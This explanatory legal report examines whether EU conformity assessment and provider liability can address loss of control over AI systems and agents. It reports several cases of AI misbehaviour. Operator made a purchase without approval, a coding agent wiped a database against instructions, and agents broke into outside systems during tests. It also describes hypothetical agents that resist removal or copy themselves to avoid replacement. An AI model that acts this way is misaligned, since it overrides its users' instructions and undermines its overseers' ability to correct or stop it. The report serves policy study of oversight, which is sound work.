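# Whether conformity assessment and provider liability address loss-of-control risks from AI

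## What loss of control, conformity assessment and provider liability mean

Under product-safety law, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets legal safety requirements before selling it, a procedure that European law calls conformity assessment. If the product injures someone, that person can claim compensation from the manufacturer. For AI, the manufacturer is usually the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Union has gone furthest in applying both instruments to AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, adopts conformity assessment from the law on goods such as machines and toys, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends the duty to compensate to software.

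Loss of control, a newer subject for lawyers, means that an AI system acts outside its operator's authority or intention and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The concern is mostly about AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human approval, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers and governments have not agreed on a single definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. It rated those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the ratings to distinguish three degrees of loss of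 control.

A *Deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before any purchase. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In CyberChain Reaction, a scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded and four were Strict.

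The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for events of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues call the boundaries inexact. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their scenarios can only fall along a diagonal, and the ratings cannot distinguish a disaster that ends quickly from a small harm that nobody can stop.

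Stix and colleagues also reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary document for providers of general-purpose models, can be read more broadly. It refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would include a coding system that wiped a whole production database after its users had told it to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code lists loss of control among risks with a significant impact on the European market. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which definitely excludes the database case. It makes sense for a study of product law to keep Deviation as the lowest degree, because product law deals mostly with small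 harms, and Stix and colleagues allow that some contained cases may be early signs of worse ones.

An ordinary malfunction is not in itself a loss of control. When users asked two early OpenAI language models about a rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The answer was wrong, but nobody had lost control of the models. Stix and colleagues regard malfunction as the trigger for every loss of control, and they include under it misalignment, where a system's goals depart from what people intended. But a malfunction leads to loss of control only if the system has enough capability, access and permissions to do harm that people cannot readily interrupt.

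Misuse also differs from loss of control because the system is under control, but in the wrong hands. A fraudster who has an AI system write convincing letters gets exactly what he asked for. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) report that much of the literature separates misuse from loss of control, though they find the discussion "diverse and divided". *The Shadow Self* (2026) instead defines loss of control as any action that does not accord with human ethical norms, with misuse, malfunction and misalignment as subtypes. That definition is convenient for testing models but poorly suited to law, where it matters a great deal whether the user or the maker caused the harm.

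### From safety requirements to recall

European product law follows much the same sequence for many kinds of goods. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the accountancy body ICAEW, lists machinery, toys, medical equipment, pressure equipment and drones among those that carry the CE mark. The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook to this body of law. It is not legally binding, but lawyers rely on it to interpret the rules.

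The legislature first writes safety requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI systems, the class that needs conformity assessment, the AI Act's requirements include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An engineer cannot tell from the term "human oversight" what to build, so European standards bodies draft technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement.

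The standards for AI are unfinished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry by January 2026, while those on risk management, oversight, robustness and cybersecurity were still working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

The manufacturer may then assess many products itself, but others must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the new Machinery Regulation, lists six categories for which outside assessment is compulsory, including vehicle lifts in garages and safety components that rely on machine learning. Elsewhere, the presence of AI does not by itself make outside assessment compulsory. The Future of Life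 Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, contains the rule for AI in regulated products such as toys. Where product law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, it may still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. Manufacturers cannot use this route until such standards or specifications exist.

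If the product passes, the manufacturer completes the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. The European Union Agency for Railways' *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)* describes the declaration as the manufacturer's statement, signed by a named employee, that the product meets all applicable requirements. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, not government approval, even when a notified body has examined the product.

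Supervision continues after the sale. National market surveillance authorities can investigate products, and the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and review experience from its use. If something is wrong, a *withdrawal* stops further supply and a *recall* deals with systems customers already have. Under the AI Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, a recall can mean returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service, or disabling its use. All three require someone to be able to switch the system off, which is difficult in a Bounded loss of control and impossible in a Strict one.

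A change to the product can start the sequence again. Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The *2022 Blue Guide*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that under the general product rules, anyone who modifies a product so heavily that it counts as new takes on the duties of an original manufacturer.

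### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

An assessor has to know what the product is for. The AI Act calls this the *intended purpose* and defines it as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The provider therefore has a large say in what the assessment covers. The Act also defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

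CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example from a lawyer at the law firm William Fry. If Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, an employee might still use it to screen CVs. Screening applicants is a high-risk use. On this view, the employer has changed Copilot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without noticing.

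Manufacturers must account for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as intended use, so they cannot exclude dangerous uses just by leaving them out of the manual. The European Commission's text of the definitions describes such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that one could reasonably expect to arise from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems. Mechanics climbing on a garage lift to reach a shelf would be an example of misuse arising from human behaviour. Misuse arising from interaction with other systems is less familiar, but it might include an agent taking instructions from another company's agent.

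Both halves of the definition start from a *use* that departs from the purpose. The person who asked Operator for the cheapest option used it for its intended purpose, no other system need have interfered, and the unwanted purchase came from the agent's own conduct, so neither term plainly describes that case. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines as distinguishing a system's objectives, which are internal and may be implicit in its behaviour, from its intended purpose, which is outward-facing and includes the context of use. In a misaligned system, the two can differ. The Act can still cover the resulting behaviour, since a high-risk system must meet the requirements on robustness and oversight, but the assessor has to find it under those headings.

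### Liability after harm

If someone asks an AI agent to tidy a folder and it deletes their family photographs, whether the provider owes compensation depends on which kind of liability applies.

Under *negligence*, the claimant must prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The dispute is about which tests the provider ran, which warnings it had, and what a careful developer would have done in its place, and much of the evidence is in the provider's files. If the provider took reasonable care, the claimant gets nothing, however bad the result.

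Under *strict liability*, a provider is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists three things the claimant must prove: that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Europe has had strict product liability for about forty years, and the revised directive explicitly includes software as a product.

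Even under strict liability, the provider pays only if the claimant establishes a defect, which roughly means that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This is seldom hard to establish when a cable has snapped. But if an agent deletes files when nobody intended it to delete anything, and it handles most folders without trouble, a court has to decide how much reliability the public may expect from a system that is unpredictable by nature.

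### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act regulates systems and models separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a *system* is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. High-risk systems need conformity assessment. Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many different systems. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce large-scale risks. A model falls into this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. General-purpose models do not receive a CE mark. An agent that runs on another company's model involves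 both a system and a model, and often two companies with different duties. Many agents are not high-risk at all. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but one that writes and deploys code is ordinarily subject only to lighter duties under the Act. The sort of system that wiped the production database would therefore normally need no conformity assessment.

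The rules begin to apply at different times:

| Law | What begins to apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Revised strict liability, for products placed on the market from this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | New safety requirements and assessment rules for machinery | 20 January 2027 |
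| AI Act | High-risk duties for the listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of October 2026, the duties on general-purpose models are the only ones in the table that already apply. Some other parts of the AI Act also apply, such as its bans on certain practices, most of which took effect in February 2025. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the two dates in the table. For machinery, the Parliament's 2023 summary still gives 14 January 2027, a date that a later correction to the regulation replaced.

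### The question and the positions on it

Views differ on whether assessment before sale and compensation after harm can address AI systems that act or learn in ways their makers did not intend. The Machinery Regulation is based on the view that assessment can work if an independent body examines the part that learns. The European Commission holds that the AI Act already covers loss of control, mainly through the duties on the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act is built around systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents do not fit this description. Supporters of stronger liability would make providers pay for the harm their systems cause, so that the companies best placed to prevent it have a reason to do so. Opponents of new duties answer that compliance already costs more than lawmakers expected, and that existing law should have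 a chance to work first.

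## The case that conformity assessment can cover machines that learn

Supporters of product rules accept that the manufacturer of a machine that learns cannot list in advance everything the machine will do. They argue that the manufacturer can still decide what the machine must never do, build it so that people can always stop and correct it, and have an independent body check both. The European Union wrote this approach into its Machinery Regulation.

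### The Commission's diagnosis

In February 2020 the European Commission reported on the safety and liability implications of AI, the Internet of Things and robotics. It found gaps in European product-safety law, including the Machinery Directive of 2006, which governs machines until the new regulation replaces it. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) followed up on the gaps for machinery and described five problems. More robots were working alongside people, and connected machinery brought its own risks. Software updates could change a machine's behaviour after it was sold. The directive assumed that every moving machine had a driver or operator, so it set no requirements for machines without one. The Commission also doubted that manufacturers could "conduct a full risk assessment on machine learning applications" before selling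 them.

Machines that learn pose a basic problem for conformity assessment, because the procedure starts from the manufacturer's own risk assessment. An engineer can list the ways a metal press might crush a hand, since the press does the same thing throughout its life. *Considerations on COM(2021)202* (EU Monitor, 2023), which reproduces the proposal's recitals, describes newer robots that work on defined tasks in structured surroundings but "can learn to perform new actions". *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that a robot may learn behaviour that the original risk assessment did not cover, although its safety certification depends on that assessment.

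The Commission still held that the manufacturer, who knows the design and production process in detail, was best placed to assess whether a machine conforms. But it proposed new safety requirements for learning and autonomous machines, and wanted to stop manufacturers from assessing high-risk machines on their own. The existing list of high-risk machines was 15 years old, and the Commission proposed adding machinery with AI systems that fulfil a safety function. Under the final law, manufacturers can still assess some high-risk machines themselves, but not those whose safety functions depend on "self-evolving" software.

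### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, lists the riskier machines in two parts of its Annex I. A notified body must assess products in Part A. Manufacturers of products in Part B, which include chainsaws, circular saws and metal presses, can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards.

A category of machinery belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four conditions, so a very dangerous machine can still fall outside it. Three of the conditions are missing harmonised standards, repeated serious accidents of a similar kind, and manufacturers repeatedly applying the standards wrongly. The fourth is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new kinds of machinery or technology. This condition made the doubt that the Commission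 expressed in 2021 a legal reason to bring in an outside examiner.

Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, where the notified body has to examine only those systems. A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by stopping a blade when a hand comes near. Software that has learned to sort parcels by size does not trigger an examination by a notified body unless it also protects someone.

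Annex III contains the safety requirements themselves. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise over the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable at the time of sale. This covers only learning that the manufacturer planned. For learning that nobody planned, the regulation relies mainly on limits to what the machine can do, which section 1.2.1 sets out in its rules on control systems:

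- The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this applies during the learning phase too.
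- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and to tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. This rule also helps with control, because an operator who knows that a robot is about to turn can stop it in time.

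These requirements match the two parts of the definition of loss of control quite closely. The limit on task and movement space addresses a machine acting outside its operator's authority, and the rules on correction and stopping address people's inability to intervene. This match is probably the best argument for the product-safety approach. A notified body does not need to predict what path a robot arm will learn if it can verify that the arm cannot reach past a set line and that the stop button works whatever the arm has learned.

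Mahler considers limits on learning necessary, but he adds that people must also be able to interrupt a robot because it could still do something unintended and harmful. He disagrees with scholars who think that the regulation offers little guidance on smart robots. He calls it a basic law on which standards and later legislation can build, rather than a complete law of robotics.

Other European Union rules also limit where autonomous machines can operate. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles cover vehicles built to drive in a predefined area, to follow a fixed route between two points, or to park themselves in predefined facilities.

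These rules are limited in two ways. Under Annex III, a manufacturer that cannot meet an objective given the state of the art must only come as close to it as possible, so "at all times" is not an absolute requirement. The regulation also excludes many machines, including most road vehicles, weapons, household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

### The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

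The Machinery Regulation covers physical safety. The AI Act applies similar ideas to a wider range of systems and also protects fundamental rights. Three of its articles matter most for systems that learn. These articles will apply directly to high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys. For machinery, the July 2026 amendments instead require the Commission to add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

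Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, and later take account of what it learns from the system's use. Defenders of the Act can fairly say that this is more than a single inspection. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

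Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Mahler finds that Article 14 and the machinery rules differ in detail but both aim to ensure that people can correct or halt a robot when it departs from safe behaviour.

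Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system should withstand errors and faults, including those arising from its interactions with people or other systems, and the provider may need to build in backups. The article also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their output can affect the data they learn from next, creating a feedback loop. For instance, a robot that avoids a crowded aisle collects hardly any new data about that aisle, so it may keep avoiding it long after the crowd has gone. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased output feeds back in this way and take measures against any loops that remain.

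Whether these articles work in practice depends on how assessors check compliance. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that a one-time inspection of a continuously learning system is inconclusive, because the system may change and its behaviour may already be hard to predict. They think the assessor should also examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and should keep checking after the system is in use. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which supervises certifiers, but wrote in their own names.

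The AI Act contains a procedure that can largely cover systems that learn. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, however, this procedure is compulsory only for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. Providers of systems for the other listed uses, such as education and employment, assess their own compliance.

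Jacobs and colleagues credit the Machinery Regulation with fixing another weakness. AI in a regulated product is high-risk under the AI Act only if product law already requires outside assessment of that product. Without that requirement, the AI isn't classed as high-risk even if adding it made the product dangerous. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for self-evolving safety functions, so these automatically count as high-risk. Most of the other product laws Jacobs and colleagues studied have no comparable rule.

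### A warehouse robot, from risk assessment to certificate

A company might want to sell a robot that carries goods between shelves and packing tables in warehouses where people also walk. The robot learns from its own trips which routes are fastest. A second learned system detects people and determines how far the robot must stay from them and when it must brake.

The company starts by determining the limits of the machine. Its intended use might be to carry loads of up to 300 kilograms on level floors. Foreseeable misuse might include workers riding on it. The company then has to identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the injuries would be, and decide which risks it needs to reduce.

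The company must also assess the risks that come from the robot's learning. The robot might learn that the aisle next to the canteen is empty all morning and start using it at full speed, endangering the fifty people who come out for lunch at noon. The company intended the robot to learn, and this result is foreseeable, so it belongs in the risk assessment. The company must first remove the hazard through design if possible, and only then may it turn to protective devices and, last, to warnings.

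The company could give the warehouse robot a map of permitted aisles and a speed limit that the learned software cannot change. The robot would still choose its own route within the map. Mahler explains that autonomous mobile machines must either stay within a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. He suggests that a hospital transport robot could keep to the pharmacy and laboratory wings, while a robot in the public corridors would have to detect people. The warehouse robot shares its aisles with workers, so it would probably need detection even with a map. The company must also provide a supervisory function that lets someone remotely stop the robot or move it to a safe place.

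Mahler points out that the user often decides what a robot should do and where, and that these decisions change. Neither the manufacturer nor the notified body can know the layout of every customer's warehouse, but they can test whether the robot stays within whatever map the customer gives it. If the customer forgets to mark a staircase, a robot that passed every test may still fall down it. Mahler expects future standards to set out how manufacturers should deal with changing tasks and spaces.

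The next step is to find out who has to assess the robot. The detection system protects people and uses machine learning, so if it counts as self-evolving, it belongs in Part A and the company needs a notified body to assess it. If the company buys the detector from a supplier that sells it separately, the supplier must have it assessed. The route planner does not need a notified body as long as it only saves time, because it then fulfils no safety function. Similarly, under the amended AI Act, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, software used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

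The company could even avoid the notified body under these Part A categories by replacing the learned detector with a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot whenever something is in its way. This may well be a good outcome, since the scanner is easier to understand and test, but then no outside examiner needs to look at the software that decides where a heavy machine drives. The limits in section 1.2.1 still apply to the route planner, because they cover the control systems of all self-evolving machines in the regulation's scope, but the manufacturer checks compliance with them itself.

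If the company keeps the learned detector, it can choose either type-examination or full quality assurance. In type-examination, the notified body examines the design of the safety system and certifies it if it meets the requirements. The company must then make sure that every robot it builds matches the certified type. In full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the company's quality system. Neither route fully satisfies Jacobs and colleagues, who want assessors to examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it. Type-examination does not require an audit of the organisation, and full quality assurance may not include a test of the AI system itself.

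After receiving the certificate, the company signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and supplies instructions, which may be digital. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists these remaining steps for all machinery. Once they are complete, the company can sell the robot throughout the European Union.

Once the robot is in use, it must keep the data on its safety-related decisions for a year and a log of later safety software versions for five years. Under the regulation, these records serve only to prove conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Mahler notes that they could also help establish who was responsible for an accident, but that access to them for this purpose may be difficult. A worker whose foot the robot ran over might therefore be unable to get the records unless another law requires disclosure.

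### Whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although the duty to use a notified body depends on that term. Some machines keep learning after they are sold, while others run on frozen models, which engineers train in advance and then leave unchanged. The warehouse robot's route planner keeps learning, but its detector might well be frozen.

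Much of the wording suggests that a machine must continue to learn. The rules on risk assessment refer to an evolution during the machine's life, and section 1.2.1 mentions a learning phase. The drafting history also supports this reading, though less clearly. The Commission proposed listing machinery with AI systems that fulfil a safety function, but the final text uses the narrower phrase. Mahler also reads the term as referring to self-learning, but notes that the regulation does not explain how the behaviour is supposed to evolve.

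Cristal Standards (2025), in a post for manufacturers, argues for the wider reading. It argues that the complexity and unpredictability that concern regulators come from training and are present whether or not the learning continues, so most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. The testing industry would gain business from this reading, but the regulation's recitals give it some support. They justify the strict rules by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen neural network can be just as dependent on its training data, and just as opaque, as one that continues to learn.

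If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, as the narrow reading holds, a frozen detector would most likely fall under the entry in Part B for devices that detect people. Its manufacturer could then apply harmonised standards and would not need a notified body. The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the wide reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. Until the Commission or a court decides, manufacturers who want to be sure they comply will have to assume the wide reading.

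This is a defect in the drafting, but it does not refute the general argument. A frozen model is easier to assess in one respect, because the version tested is the version customers get, although it can still fail in a situation unlike any in its training data. The Commission can also correct the list without a new law, by adding categories to Annex I or moving them from one part to the other, and it must report by 20 July 2028 on how the regulation is working.

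### Physical workspaces and the open internet

The other objection is more serious for loss of control. The Machinery Regulation works by confining a machine to a space, and a software agent on the internet has no such space. The regulation also doesn't cover such an agent, because machinery in the legal sense has at least one moving part, and software falls under the regulation only in connection with a machine, for example as a safety component. The regulation can therefore serve at most as a model for rules on browser agents.

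Supporters can answer that the regulation limits tasks as well as movement, and that a task is not a physical thing. The equivalent of a fence would be permissions that specify which websites the agent may open, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. An assessor could test whether the agent stays within them.

This answer is reasonable, but permissions limit an agent less than walls limit a robot. A robot's reach depends on its arm, its battery and the building, all of which an engineer can measure. What an agent can do on a permitted website depends on the site, which its owner may change at any time. A single permission can also be very broad. For example, an agent allowed to send emails can send them to anyone, about anything.

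How the developer imposes the limit also matters. OpenAI's agent Operator made its unwanted purchase even though the company had trained it to ask first. Such training works more like an instruction than a physical barrier. Withholding the user's payment details would have been closer to a barrier, but it would also have prevented Operator from making purchases the user had approved. The manufacturer of a warehouse robot rarely has to make this choice, because a robot that cannot leave its aisles can still do its whole job.

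## The European Commission's case that the AI Act already covers loss of control

Permissions constrain a software agent less reliably than walls constrain a robot. For the most capable AI models, the European Commission relies instead on a different part of the AI Act, which requires the company behind a model to assess and reduce large-scale risks, whatever product the model is later used in. The Commission counts loss of control among those risks and concludes that Europe needs no new law to address it.

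### The Commission's statements in autumn 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 forced the Commission to explain its position. OpenAI revealed that during a cybersecurity test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

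Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that when journalists asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In a statement, the Commission added that companies with the most capable models already have to look for and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The duty covers a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

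Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the same case at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, where she said that "AI must remain under human direction" (Constantin, 2026). According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), she recalled that agents had escaped their environments over the summer, inserted malicious code and manipulated people, and said that the EU already had a legal framework for such problems. She said the framework covers every advanced model on the European market, whether the provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. She conceded that modern AI agents did not exist when the EU launched the AI Act, but was confident that the rules could keep up with them.

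She went further with reporters at the summit, saying that the AI Act clearly requires control of AI systems, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That fairly describes Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it overstates the Act's wording on general-purpose models.

### From the definition of systemic risk to the duties of Article 55

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention loss of control. The Commission infers that the Act covers this risk from a definition, a passage in the preamble and a general duty to reduce risk.

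Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the many products that other companies build on it.

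An agent that locked hospitals out of their own computers would probably meet this definition, but Operator's unwanted purchase would not, because one wrong order harms hardly anyone beyond the customer. The purchase would matter more if it revealed a fault that made the model ignore instructions in every product that used it. The AI Act's duties on models therefore target Bounded and Strict loss of control, and apply to a Deviation mainly when it is a warning sign.

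The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is open to some dispute. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that, according to Anthropic, the attacks on the three organisations used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A provider could object that any hacker, or any older model with a list of common passwords, presents the same risk. This objection seems weak to the extent that the dangerous capability was carrying out a multi-step attack without supervision, rather than guessing a password.

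Recital 110, in the preamble, comes closest to naming loss of control. It says that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend partly on the model's autonomy and access to tools. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the concerns that international work has identified, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties. A court could cite recital 110 to read loss of control into the definition, but the Commission could not fine a company for breaching the recital.

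Articles 51 and 52 determine which models fall into the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The duties in Articles 53 and 54 have little to do with control. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it.

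The safety duties are in Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
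- keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

The Commission relies mostly on the second duty. Based on the word "development", it says that the rules apply from the start of training, although lawyers disagree about how far they apply to a model that is still in testing. Article 55 requires mitigation without specifying how low the risk must be, whereas Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

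### What the Code of Practice asks of a provider

The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

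A company preparing a model for a coding agent, for example, would first write a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It must give the framework to the AI Office and review it at least once a year. During development it runs lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing or at a new stage of training, and it carries out the full assessment before release.

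The company must assess loss of control even if it considers the risk irrelevant to a coding tool, because the Code names it as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for every covered model. The other three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, the coding agent might copy itself to a rented server after learning that its operator plans to replace it.

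An appendix lists what to look for in the model. Several of the *capabilities* on the list bear directly on loss of control:

- working autonomously and planning over long periods;
- using tools, including a computer;
- recognising that a test is under way;
- evading human oversight;
- copying or improving itself, and automating AI research.

The appendix separately lists *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. These include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and disregard for the law. Testing only whether a model can delete a backup will not reveal whether it would do so unasked.

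The Code also requires evaluators to draw out the model's full abilities. They must give it tools and supporting software comparable to those it will have in use, so the company has to test the coding model with a command line and a code repository, not just with written questions. This requirement addresses a common complaint about AI testing, that a model behaves harmlessly in a chat window but differently with access to a server. Evaluators must also try to rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming.

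Realistic tests also create a danger. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulated environment. The test meant to measure the risk led to the break-ins. The Code's security measures cover models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems, and they should lead a provider to treat its test environment as a place where control can fail.

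### Risk tiers and the decision not to proceed

After the evaluation, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The coding company might set one tier at the model finishing a day's programming without help, and a higher one at the model copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there.

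The provider must then apply a safety margin, because the measurements may be wrong. Evaluators may have missed an ability, users may find ways to get more out of the model after release, and safeguards may fail or the model may get around them. If the coding agent copied itself in one attempt out of fifty, a provider applying a sensible margin would treat the higher tier as close.

Under the Code, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take steps to make them acceptable, by holding back the release, restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards and assessing it again. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, releasing it in stages, and making its written reasoning visible to the people who monitor it. The commitment not to proceed goes further than most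 product law, because it can stop work on a model the company has no immediate plan to sell.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Around the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its justification for proceeding.

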